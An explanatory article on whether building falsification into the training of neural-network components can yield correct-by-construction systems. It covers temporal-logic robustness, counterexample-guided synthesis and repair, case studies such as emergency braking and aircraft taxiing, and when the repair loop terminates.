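# Can building falsification into the design of learned components yield systems that are correct by construction?

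## What does "correct by construction" mean for a system that learns?

A system is correct by construction when the process that produces it guarantees that it meets its specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. In most engineering, people build something, test it, repair what fails and test again, so their confidence in it comes from testing. With a correct-by-construction method, they develop the argument for correctness along with the product. An early example is Edsger Dijkstra's method of deriving programs, in which the programmer starts from the condition that must hold when the program ends and works backwards to the code, so that the finished program already has a proof.

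The idea belongs to formal methods, the field of computer science that uses mathematical proof to specify, design and check systems. Chip designers use its tools routinely, and engineers have used them to find software bugs and security holes. Over the past decade, researchers in the field have asked whether the idea extends to systems with learned components. A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. A neural network is a mathematical function containing thousands, millions or more numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Fitting those examples well does not guarantee that the network will behave correctly on any other input.

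### Verification, falsification and synthesis

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a specification φ. The output is yes or no, depending on whether S running together with E satisfies φ. Some tools attach a proof to a yes, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a concrete run in which the system violates φ.

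The 2020 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* uses a car with automatic emergency braking as its running example. S contains the brakes, the program that controls them, the camera, and a neural network that detects objects in the camera's images. E contains the other vehicles, the pedestrians and the driver. φ requires the moving car to keep a safe distance from everything else on the road. S and E form a closed loop, because braking changes the distance, the distance changes the next image, and the next image changes the braking. A mistake by the network therefore does not always cause a violation of φ. If the network overlooks a parked van 200 metres away for a tenth of a second, the car can still stop in time.

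*Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of lecture slides by Seshia (2021), sorts formal methods by the question they address. Specification covers what the system must do, verification covers why it does or doesn't do it, and synthesis covers how to make a system that does. Correct-by-construction design is synthesis. A synthesis program takes an environment model E and a specification φ and produces a system S, whereas a verification program needs a finished S as input.

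A falsifier is a program that searches for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, so an empty result means only that a certain amount of searching found nothing. A verifier can prove that no counterexample exists within the model it is given. The two are easy to confuse because both produce counterexamples and because researchers use the terms loosely. Seshia et al., for example, use "formal verification" broadly enough to include simulation that only looks for violations.

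### Two older models: chips and controllers

Hardware design is the most familiar example of correctness by construction. Engineers describe a chip at the register-transfer level, writing a program that specifies how data moves between storage elements on each clock tick. Software then translates this description into a network of logic gates, and the gates into a physical layout. Between steps, engineers can run equivalence checkers, which are programs that prove that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. These checks can catch an error introduced at one step before it reaches the next.

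The other model needs no human draft. In reactive synthesis, an algorithm receives a specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, and computes a controller or circuit that satisfies it. The logician Alonzo Church first posed the problem. One standard solution treats it as a game in which the environment chooses inputs, the system chooses outputs, and the system wins if the specification holds. A strategy that wins whatever the environment does is the design. If the environment has a winning strategy instead, no correct design exists, and the designer learns that before building anything.

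Synthesis from linear temporal logic, the usual language for such specifications, is complete for doubly exponential time, so in the worst case the running time grows as an exponential of an exponential of the specification's length. That result gave synthesis a reputation for being hopeless. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, partly avoided the problem by restricting the form of the specification. Their class, GR(1), covers statements of the kind "if the environment keeps doing these things infinitely often, the system will keep doing those things infinitely often". According to *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024), this restriction reduces the complexity from doubly to singly exponential in the number of basic propositions.

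Bloem's team tried the method on an industrial component, the arbiter of a bus standard from the chip designer Arm. The arbiter decides which of several devices (the "masters") may use a shared connection next. The specification had four assumptions about the environment and eleven guarantees. Synthesis took a few seconds for 2 masters, about an hour and a half for 10, and 21 hours for 12. The circuit for 10 masters was about a hundred times larger than a hand-made one.

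Two other remarks from the same case study matter more for learned systems than the running times. Synthesis removed the need to verify the circuit, but somebody still had to validate the specification, and Arm's helpdesk found errors in an early version of it. The guarantee also covered only environments that met the assumptions. Bloem and colleagues noted that the synthesised system could behave arbitrarily once an assumption failed. So even for a finite circuit with no learning, "correct" meant correct relative to a φ that people wrote and an E that they assumed.

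Recent work has changed how the design comes about. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a large reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering) reads the specification and proposes a circuit. A model checker, which is a verifier for finite systems, then either proves the circuit correct or returns a counterexample, and the model uses the counterexample to repair its proposal. On the 1,586 problems of the 2025 synthesis competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of counterexamples. The best dedicated tool solved 1,297. (A problem also counts as solved when the answer is a proof that no correct circuit exists.)

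This is a counterexample-guided loop, a design process that alternates between proposing a component and searching for failures to guide the next proposal. The language model that proposes circuits can produce wrong ones, and the researchers say its output is not correct by construction. The guarantee comes from the model checker, because a circuit counts as finished only once the checker has proved it correct. That guarantee is limited when circuits must work for any number of clients, as the researchers required, because no algorithm can verify such circuits in general. They therefore checked each design at particular sizes, up to the largest in the competition, so a design that passed was proved correct only at those sizes.

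In that experiment, the learned model designs the product, which is an ordinary circuit. The problem is harder when the product itself contains the learned part. A circuit has finitely many states and its signals are zeros and ones, while a car with a neural network in it has speeds, distances and images. The car's model is often a simulator that can be run but not reasoned about as a formula. A search for failures must then rely mainly on running the simulator, and it needs a way to tell a comfortable pass from a narrow one.

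### Temporal logic and the robustness value

Signal temporal logic provides that. It is a temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, and its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time window. The requirement that a car never touch an obstacle during a run of T seconds looks like this:

φ = G[0,T] (d(t) > 0)

G means "globally" (always), and d(t) is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t. In ordinary logic, the formula is either true or false of a given run. It is true whether the car passes the obstacle at 40 metres or at 4 centimetres, so its truth value is little help in searching for a crash.

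The robustness value replaces true and false with a number saying how far the run is from violating the specification. For this formula it is the smallest distance at any moment of the run:

ρ = min over t in [0,T] of d(t)

The first car scores 40 and the second 0.04. A longer formula's score comes from the scores of its parts. A basic condition of the form h ≥ 0 has the value h, "not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the minimum over its time window and "eventually" takes the maximum (strictly, the infimum and supremum). Any specification φ in the logic therefore turns a run into one number, which is positive if the run satisfies φ and negative if the run violates it.

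Under the formula above, a collision scores 0 rather than a negative number, because a physical distance cannot fall below zero. Seshia instead writes the requirement with a safety margin δ. "The distance always exceeds δ" becomes the minimum of d(t) − δ, which is negative as soon as the distance is smaller than δ.

Because ρ is a number, we can search for failures by minimising it over all permitted starting states and input signals, stopping when it goes negative. According to *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015), the introduction of such numerical semantics for temporal logic started falsification by optimisation.

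*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a small example in which a simulated car with an automatic gearbox must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven numbers describe the throttle over time and three describe the brake, so each candidate input is a point in a ten-dimensional box. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, with the brake off, gives a top speed of 119.6 within the window and a robustness value of about +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and −0.21, which is a counterexample. A true-or-false check would have recorded the first run as a pass and lost the useful information that it nearly failed.

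The minimum is usually harder to find than this. The nested minima and maxima give ρ kinks and many local low points, and the simulator usually has no formula to differentiate, so most falsifiers rely on heuristic search. Falsifiers are getting better. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a language model the names of the signals and let it choose the inputs. On 14 of 21 benchmark specifications, it needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools. On six, it typically found a counterexample in its first simulation.

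Better search still does not prove that a system is correct. Let ρ* be the smallest robustness value over all permitted runs. Every simulation yields a value of at least ρ*, so simulations can only bound ρ* from above. One negative value is enough to show that the system violates its specification. Proving that the system meets it requires a lower bound on ρ* that is greater than zero, and no finite number of simulations provides that by itself when the inputs are continuous. If the lowest value in a million simulations is 0.42, they have shown only that ρ* is at most 0.42.

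### The ambition and its authors' doubt

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* put correct-by-construction design on the agenda for learned systems, though not in its first version. The July 2016 version lists five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling systems that learn, generating training data, and making verification programs scale. Design for correctness became the fifth challenge in the October 2017 revision, where Seshia and colleagues called it "perhaps the toughest challenge of all". They wrote that a full solution would require solving the other four first, but they thought work could begin before then, since designing a component with verification in mind may make it easier to specify, model and check.

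The goal is to start from a formal specification and produce a learned component that provably satisfies it. The 2020 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* divides this task into choosing the data, model structure, features and training algorithm settings, and debugging the model or the specification when the attempt fails. It proposes formal inductive synthesis, which uses examples to produce a program that also satisfies a formal specification. A learner proposes a component and an oracle answers its queries. For the braking system, the oracle could be a falsifier that returns runs in which an error by the neural network causes the car to violate its distance requirement.

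That last suggestion does not quite fit the goal of correctness by construction. A loop that uses a falsifier as its oracle ends when the falsifier stops finding failures, which shows only that the search found none in the final component. To meet the definition at the head of this section, the loop also needs something with the power of a verifier before it ends, or a mathematical argument about the search in its place.

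In 2017 the authors themselves wrote that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to synthesise correct-by-construction AI systems "in many scenarios", including autonomous driving. The first reason they gave was that verification is undecidable in most instances, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every system in the class. Even for linear hybrid systems, which combine discrete switching with simple continuous motion, no algorithm can decide in general whether a system will ever reach a given state. The second reason was that environments such as city traffic are hard to model. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone predict how other drivers will behave.

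The second reason is stronger, because a designer cannot choose the traffic her system will meet. Undecidability applies to a whole class of systems, but she needs only one that works and has a proof, and she is free to pick a component she can prove correct. That freedom is much of the appeal of building verification into the design.

The wording of this doubt changed over the years. The 2020 revision drops the phrase "in many scenarios" and describes both synthesis and verification as difficult "without making restrictive assumptions". This claim is broader because it no longer singles out certain domains, but it also gives a way out, which is to accept restrictive assumptions and state them. The 2022 revision, published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, omits the sentence about synthesis and says that correct-by-construction methods "hold promise" but remain "in their infancy".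 It adds that some training techniques can already enforce properties on neural networks, but that nobody has yet achieved provably safe deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from sensor input to action.

The 2022 text still describes verification as undecidable in general, and it holds that there will always be environments in which a system has no provable guarantee, because nobody can specify them in advance. All three revisions conclude that proofs at design time need support from checks during operation, for instance a verified backup controller that can take over. The 2022 text differs in emphasis, expressing somewhat more hope than before of proving things about a learned component, but no more hope of describing the world around it.

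### What the ambition needs

A finished design must support the claim that S, running together with E, satisfies φ. A counterexample-guided loop can establish this claim for a system with learned parts only if five conditions hold.

- The loop stops. Retraining on one counterexample can create another elsewhere, so an end to the alternation between training and search is not automatic. It also has to stop for the right reason, with a proof and not with an exhausted budget.
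- The proof is affordable. Twelve bus masters took 21 hours with no neural network involved, and the networks in the Berkeley group's own braking example had up to 60 million parameters.
- The specification is right. A verifier will prove a mistaken φ as readily as a sound one, and for a component that recognises pedestrians it is unclear what φ would even be. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead.
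- The environment model is faithful. It must include every behaviour that the real environment can produce and that bears on φ. If it includes far too many others, the search returns failures that could never happen, and no usable design passes.
- The argument from parts to whole is valid. Large systems are too big to verify in one piece, so engineers verify components separately, each under a contract: a statement of what the component assumes of its surroundings and what it then guarantees. The guarantees have to imply φ for the whole, and each component's assumptions have to hold when the others are running beside it.

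## How does falsification become part of the design of a learned component?

Falsification becomes part of the design when engineers use the failures it finds to change the component and then search again, instead of running a falsifier once as a final test on a finished system. This loop comes from program synthesis, where the search for failures could end in a proof.

Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, let programmers leave holes in a program. The programmer also supplies a slow but plainly correct version of the same function, which acts as the specification. One of their examples marks the rightmost zero in a binary word x. A programmer who half remembers the fast way of doing this can write:

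~(x + ??) & (x + ??)

Here ~ flips every bit, & keeps a 1 only where both sides have one, and each ?? is an unknown constant. Two solvers take turns. The first looks for constants that give the right output on the few inputs collected so far. The second checks those constants against every possible input. It either confirms that the program is correct or returns an input on which the program fails, and that input joins the collection.

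Suppose the words have four bits and the collection contains only the input 0000, for which the correct output is 0001. The constants 1110 and 0001 produce that output, but for the input 0001 they produce 0000 instead of 0010. Once the input 0001 is added to the collection, the first solver may propose the constants 0000 and 0001, which are correct for every word.

Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. It must end if the number of inputs is finite, and in practice it needed few rounds. Synthesizing a program to reverse the bits of a 64-bit word took 59 rounds, although there are 2^64 possible inputs. The number of rounds grew with the number of unknown bits in the holes, not the number of inputs. The same method produced the hardest part of an implementation of the AES cipher in about an hour.

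Seshia (2017), in *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, applied the scheme to neural networks, replacing the second solver with a falsifier. With this change, the loop no longer proves the result correct or ensures that each new candidate fits all past examples. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, explain that synthesis programs look for a candidate that fits every example exactly, while ordinary machine learning tolerates some errors and minimises an overall cost. A retrained network may therefore fail again on the example that prompted the retraining.

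### One round of the loop

For a network inside a larger system, a round goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers train the network on an initial set of examples.
2. They describe the situations the system may meet with a short list of quantities, such as the time of day and the positions of other cars. Each choice of values gives one simulated run of the whole system.
3. A search program looks for a run with a negative robustness value, often using the values of earlier runs to choose the next one.
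4. The engineers work out what caused each failure.
5. They change the design. Usually this means new training data, but it can also mean different training settings or a new controller around the network.
6. They retrain the network and go back to step 2, until the search finds nothing or the budget runs out.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a software toolkit for this work. The user supplies a simulator, the system and a specification, and usually describes the environment in Scenic, a programming language for scenes. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run produces a new scene that fits the description. For example, a program might place one car within half a metre of a given spot and another 5 to 8 metres behind it.

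VerifAI searches over these meaningful quantities instead of pixels, so the failures it finds are scenes that could plausibly occur. Some of its search methods spread their tests evenly without using earlier results, while others move towards the situations in which the system has come closest to failing. The toolkit stores the failures in an error table, with a row for each failure and a column for each quantity.

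In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to start changing lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. The search could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange. The moving car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

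Some failures can be fixed with more training data, but others require a change to the system's design. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) describes one of each from the same scenario. In the first, the network estimated that the cones were 14.5 metres away when they were 30 metres away, and the remedy was to collect such images and retrain. In the second, the car's speed was below 15, which violated an assumption behind its controller. More images would not have helped, so the engineers had to revise the assumption and redesign the controller.

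The same search can choose training settings. Dreossi's team reversed the objective for a simulated car that must build up momentum to climb a steep hill, so that a network counted as a "failure" if it had learned to reach the top. The error table then listed training settings that worked.

### Which mistakes matter?

Camera images form a very large search space. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) addresses this problem for an automatic emergency brake. In the simulation, a car drives towards a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the gap up to 30 metres, and beyond that only a camera and an image classifier can alert the braking system. The specification is that the gap always stays above zero.

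The car starts at a speed of 0 to 40 mph and a distance of 0 to 60 metres. Simulations can easily cover those two ranges. But the camera's images have 1,000 by 600 pixels in three colours, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible images.

The team therefore began by taking the network out. They replaced it with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and mapped the starting speeds and distances from which the car stops in time. Then they did the same with a classifier that is always wrong. Neither map needs any images. Together they divide the starting conditions into three groups:

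- The car crashes even when the classifier is always right. No improvement to the network can help.
- The car stops in time even when the classifier is always wrong. The network's mistakes make no difference.
- The car stops in time with the first classifier and crashes with the second. Here the outcome depends on the network.

Dreossi and his co-authors call the last group the region of uncertainty. If U⁺ is the set of starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier, and U⁻ is the set that is safe with the always-wrong one, the region is

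R = U⁺ \ U⁻

which means everything in U⁺ that is not also in U⁻. (The maps come from sampling, so their borders are approximate.)

The team then searched this region for images that the real classifier gets wrong. They pasted a car onto a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran 1,000 evenly spread combinations through AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and fitted a simpler function to predict where AlexNet fails. On 300 further images, this function disagreed with AlexNet about 9% of the time. It showed that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data included too few of them.

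Finally, the researchers put the real network back and simulated the suspicious cases. At 25 mph and 40 metres, with a dim image of a car in the middle of the road, the robustness value was -24.60. The negative value means the gap had closed, and the simulated car evidently kept going well past the point of impact. At 28 mph and 50 metres, AlexNet was also wrong, but the value was 9.93, so the car stopped with almost 10 metres to spare.

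They also checked that the classifier's mistake caused the failure. A run at 27 mph and 45 metres had scored -23.86. When they moved the obstacle to the side of the image, where AlexNet could recognise it, a run at the same speed and distance scored 9.09.

A second classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated error on an image of a car 4.88 metres away. A test of the network alone would have counted this as a fault, but the error had no effect in the whole system because the brake relies on radar at that distance.

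The team's other case study used a driving simulator in which a car has to brake for cows. They trained a network on 800 road images and tested it on another 200, where its accuracy was 0.95. They then varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image. They found a cluster of misclassified images and at least one isolated case, which the accuracy on ordinary images had given little indication of. In most of the simulations that used such images, the car hit the cow.

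The study found failures but did not retrain the networks. Dreossi and colleagues wrote that one cannot expect to prove systems of this kind correct, though they thought the same division of the problem might support a proof if a verifier replaced the falsifier.

### Training on the failures

The most direct way to use a failure is to add it to the training data. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tried this with squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in road images. They built an image generator with 14 adjustable settings, including the background, the positions of the cars and the brightness. Since the generator places the cars, their positions are known and no one has to label the images by hand.

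The team measured precision, the share of the network's detections that are real cars, and recall, the share of real cars that it detects. After training on 1,500 generated images, the network scored 0.98 on both measures over 750 test images. The team then searched the same generator for images on which either score fell below 0.75. On a test set of such failures, average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.76.

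Next they added 750 other failures to the training data and retrained the network. With their best method of choosing the failures, the scores on that test set rose to 0.80 and 0.88. Some of this gain is probably an artefact, because almost any retrained network would do better on examples the original network got wrong. A fairer comparison is with ordinary data augmentation, which crops, mirrors and blurs existing training images. That method reached 0.70 and 0.81, so adding the failures does seem to have helped more than augmentation alone would.

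The error table made the search more efficient. The researchers identified the car models and backgrounds that appeared most often among the failures and searched only those. In 10,000 attempts they found 329 failures, compared with 103 using uniform random sampling. Adding 250 images chosen with the help of the table improved the network about as much as 750 had before.

They also repeated the cycle. Finding enough failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. They gave up on the fourth after more than 50 hours and had no proof about the final network. The network's scores on the original test set rose slightly over these rounds. Failures became harder to find but no milder. Average precision on newly found failures was 0.70 for the original network, 0.59 after one round of retraining and 0.53 after two.

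All of these failures were mistakes by the network alone. The researchers did not check whether any of them would cause a car to crash, and they left the use of whole-system failures to future work.

### Finding the cause first

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) worked with a whole system, TaxiNet, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing program that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A hand-written controller then steers the plane.

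Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many of the tests began with the plane up to 8 metres away, so for those the team used a weaker specification:

φ = F[0,10] G (CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE, the cross-track error, is the plane's distance from the centreline in metres, and F means "eventually". The plane must come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

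The team at Berkeley did not know which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not predict the gaps in that data. They wrote a Scenic program that varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the plane's starting position, and ran about 4,000 simulations in the flight simulator X-Plane. The plane met the specification in only 55% of them and left the runway in 9.1%. Random sampling was enough to find these failures.

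To find what caused the failures, the team replaced the network's estimates with the true values, much like the use of a perfect classifier in the braking study. Every failing run then passed, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

The error table showed that the plane did badly in the early morning, and that it veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, even though the images were bright and it did very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

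They then trained new versions of the network on new sets of images, each the same size as the original:

| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, sampled at random from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, spread evenly over the same conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set with extra images from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

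Most of the improvement came from the new random set, which covered the full range of conditions and made no use of individual failures. Focusing the training on the problem areas added about three percentage points but made the plane less accurate along the rest of the runway. The plane still typically strayed by several metres near the crossing.

Adding failures to an existing training set worked even less well. Starting from the network that had scored 82%, the team continued training with 20% more images. When the extra images were ordinary, the score rose to 85%. When they came from conditions in which the network tended to fail, the score stayed at 82%, and when they all showed the runway crossing, it fell to 73%. This result is quite different from the one with squeezeDet and suggests that falsification helped here mainly by exposing gaps in the original data.

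Fremont and colleagues called the remaining 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype and they had gone through the loop only once. This study also ended without a proof. In their 2021 tutorial, Seshia and colleagues drew the lesson that retraining cannot remove every counterexample, and turned to monitors that run during operation.

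### Where the right answer comes from

The simulator can supply the right answer for a camera image. This is harder for a network that controls a vehicle, because we can know that a drone left its flight path without knowing what it should have done a second earlier.

In *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019) trained small neural networks to imitate a slower controller that uses model predictive control. This controller plans a short sequence of actions by solving an optimisation problem, carries out the first action, and then plans again. They trained networks to imitate it because it works well but takes a lot of computing. The networks had to steer a simulated car or a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) along a path without leaving a corridor around it.

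Their falsifier starts with a run that stays inside the corridor and finds the moment when the vehicle comes closest to the edge. It then uses the derivatives of the vehicle's motion and of the network to calculate how to shift the starting point so that the vehicle goes closer still. After several steps, it starts again from a random point. The search found between 7 and 47 failures in each of ten quadrotor networks, while 250 random starts found none. For one of the car networks, however, it found no failures and random sampling found two.

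When the falsifier found a failure, the researchers computed what the slower controller would have done at the points along that run. Where its action differed enough from the network's, they added it to the training data. Each round added 50 examples for the quadrotor or 100 for the car.

Clavière and colleagues tried this on 50 combinations of vehicle, path and network. In 44 of them, the loop produced a network for which the falsifier found no failures within its budget, usually in five rounds or fewer. The other six still had failures after 25 rounds. They counted the 44 as successes, but left proofs about the final networks to future work.

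Dang, Donzé and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Counter-Example Guided Imitation Learning of Feedback Controllers from Temporal Logic Specifications*. They pointed out that a network can meet a specification without closely following the slower controller's path, and may even do better than that controller in places. They therefore searched for violations of a temporal-logic requirement rather than departures from the path.

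Their example was a flying robot that has to settle near a target point. To compare controllers, they varied the numbers in the requirement, such as the time allowed for settling, and measured how large a range of requirements each controller failed to meet. The first network's range was 2.12 times as large as the slower controller's. By the fifth round the ratio had fallen to 1.25, though the network still had trouble holding the robot close to the target. They did not prove the final network correct.

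More recent work has changed other parts of the loop. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) trains a ship planner by trial and error, so the planner needs no expert to imitate. When the planner fails in a scenario, the method adds that scenario to the training set.

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) presents a method that trains a simplified model of a system on experiments, then searches for failures in the model. Since the model may be wrong, the method tests each failure on the real system. If the real system passes, the method adds that run to the model's training data and searches again.

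Both of these methods use falsifiers, so neither can produce a proof. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead finds counterexamples with a verifier, and its loop ends when the verifier confirms the required conditions or time runs out.

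## When does the loop stop, and what has it shown by then?

The program-synthesis loop of Solar-Lezama and colleagues was guaranteed to stop, because each round used up one of a finite number of inputs. Inputs such as speed and distance vary continuously, so engineers who retrain a neural network could in principle keep finding and fixing failures forever.

In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) worked out some of the conditions under which the loop must end. They studied repair, which means changing a trained network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the network meets a specification it used to violate.

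Let θ stand for the weights and X for the set of inputs that the specification covers. Let g(θ, x) be a number that is negative exactly when the network violates the specification on input x, much like a robustness value for a single input. Finally, let J(θ) measure how badly the network does its ordinary job. Repair is then the following problem:

minimise J(θ), subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X

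If X is infinite, so is the list of constraints, so the loop handles a few at a time. In each round it finds the best θ that satisfies the constraints for the counterexamples collected so far, then searches X for another input with g below zero. It stops when a verifier proves that none exists.

At that point the network is correct, and it is also the best correct one. The final θ has the lowest J of all those that satisfy the collected constraints. Any other correct θ satisfies those constraints too, so it cannot do better. (If the repair step finds only a local minimum, the result is a local minimum of the full problem.)

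Boetius et al. call a search program "sound" if the counterexamples it reports are real, and "complete" if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. A falsifier is sound but not complete, while a verifier is both. Elsewhere in verification, "sound" often means that a tool's proofs are always right, which is closer to "complete" as Boetius et al. use it.

They also distinguish two kinds of verifier. An optimal verifier returns the worst-case counterexample, the input with the lowest g, while an early-exit verifier returns the first counterexample it finds. Either can prove that no counterexample exists, but they affect the loop differently.

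### Where the loop must end, and where it need not

If g is linear in x and X is a box or some other closed shape with flat sides, the lowest value of g always occurs at one of X's finitely many corners. An optimal verifier must therefore eventually return a corner that is already in the collection. The current θ satisfies the constraint there, so even the worst input passes and the loop stops. This argument covers linear regression and other linear models.

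A similar argument works for a single neuron. If we change one input and hold the others fixed, g only rises or only falls, so we can move from any worst-case input to a corner without increasing g.

Small linear models don't need the loop, because constraints at the corners are enough. Boetius and colleagues tested this on models that predict a number's position in a sorted list of 190,000 integers. Each requirement covered an interval, which has only two ends, so they could write down all the constraints and solve the problem in one step. With a permitted error of 100 places, 72% of the models met their specification, compared with 58% and 30% for two existing tools that use the loop. The direct method finds a solution whenever one exists (apart from a tiny numerical margin), so the other 28% of the models could not have met the specification with any weights.

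With an unlimited set of inputs, the loop can run for ever even if it always gets worst-case counterexamples. One example from the same study has a single weight θ and this requirement:

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x

The cost J is max(0, −θ), so the repair step favors values of θ that are not negative. But only values of −1 or below meet the requirement, and −1 has the lowest cost among them. Suppose the loop starts at θ = 0 and the verifier returns x = 0. Moving θ to 1 fixes that input and keeps J at 0, but then x = 1 fails. Moving θ to 2 fixes x = 1, but then x = 2 fails, and every round takes θ further from −1.

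Most practical specifications fall between these cases because they concern a neural network with bounded inputs. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends for these specifications. The argument from corners fails because the worst input can lie anywhere inside X and can move whenever the weights change. The runaway example does not apply either, because the inputs cannot grow without limit.

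This case still appears to be open. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to controllers that learn by trial and error, and restates that the loop is not guaranteed to terminate in general. No later proof either way seems to have been published.

On a real computer, the loop must eventually end if each new network has to handle every earlier counterexample correctly. The computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many networks, and none can come up twice. Jha and Seshia make the same point about any finite set of candidates. But even a small aircraft collision avoidance network that Boetius's team used in their experiments has 13,305 weights. At 32 bits each, this argument shows only that the loop ends within 2^425,760 rounds.

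### An example with one weight

Boetius and colleagues use a very simple problem to show why the choice of counterexample matters. The task is to find the θ closest to zero for which

θ − x ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1

The answer is θ = 1. The loop starts with no counterexamples, so it proposes θ = 0. An optimal verifier returns x = 1, where θ − x has its lowest value, −1. The smallest θ that passes on this input is 1. The verifier finds no further counterexample, and the loop ends after one repair.

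An early-exit verifier may return any x greater than θ. Suppose that in round N it returns

x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2)

The repair step always chooses the smallest θ that passes on the inputs collected so far, which is the latest x:

| Round | Counterexample | New θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1,000 | about 0.499 | about 0.499 |

θ creeps towards 1/2 and never reaches it. After each round θ passes on every counterexample in the collection, yet it fails on more than half of all inputs.

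This sequence is unlucky, but the loop would not end with ordinary luck either. If the verifier picked a counterexample at random between θ and 1, each round would close half of the remaining gap on average. After 20 rounds, the average gap would be about one millionth. Failures would become very rare, but θ would almost certainly never reach 1.

The loop can fail to stop partly because the repair step moves θ only as far as it has to. If each repair went 0.01 further, every round would raise θ by more than 0.01, since every new counterexample is larger than the current θ. The loop would then end within 100 rounds, whichever counterexamples it got. The final θ could be as high as 1.01, which is correct but not the smallest solution.

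The same argument works for neural networks under some extra conditions. Suppose that each repair achieves g ≥ ε on all the collected counterexamples, for some fixed margin ε > 0, and that the weights stay within fixed limits, so that g never changes faster than some rate L as x moves. Then no later network can fail within ε/L of an old counterexample. Each new counterexample is therefore at least ε/L from all the old ones, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many such points, so the loop must stop.

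The case with no margin and no limits on the weights remains open. The repair step might also fail to find weights that achieve the margin. And the bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so for an image classifier it is as useless in practice as counting all possible networks.

### Does a better counterexample help?

Jha and Seshia studied this question for programs. In their theory, a learner queries an oracle. The oracle may answer a "counterexample query" by reporting that it has found no counterexample, as a falsifier does. To answer a "correctness query", it must confirm or refute the candidate, which requires a verifier.

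If there are infinitely many candidate programs, the learner succeeds when it settles on a correct program and never changes it again. Jha and Seshia compared what a learner can achieve with oracles that return different kinds of counterexample. Some return any counterexample, some return a minimal one, for instance the shortest, and some return only counterexamples smaller than a correct example the learner has already seen. The last restriction resembles a practice in industry, where engineers often simulate a system for only as long as its longest known good run and expect errors to show up by then.

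For a learner with unlimited memory, minimal counterexamples are no more powerful than arbitrary ones, and restricting the size of counterexamples makes some learnable classes of program unlearnable. With limited memory, minimal and arbitrary counterexamples are still equally powerful. The size restriction has disadvantages here too, but it also lets a learner succeed on some classes where the other kinds of counterexample are not enough. This is presumably because the learner can infer something from a counterexample's size about earlier examples that it could not store.

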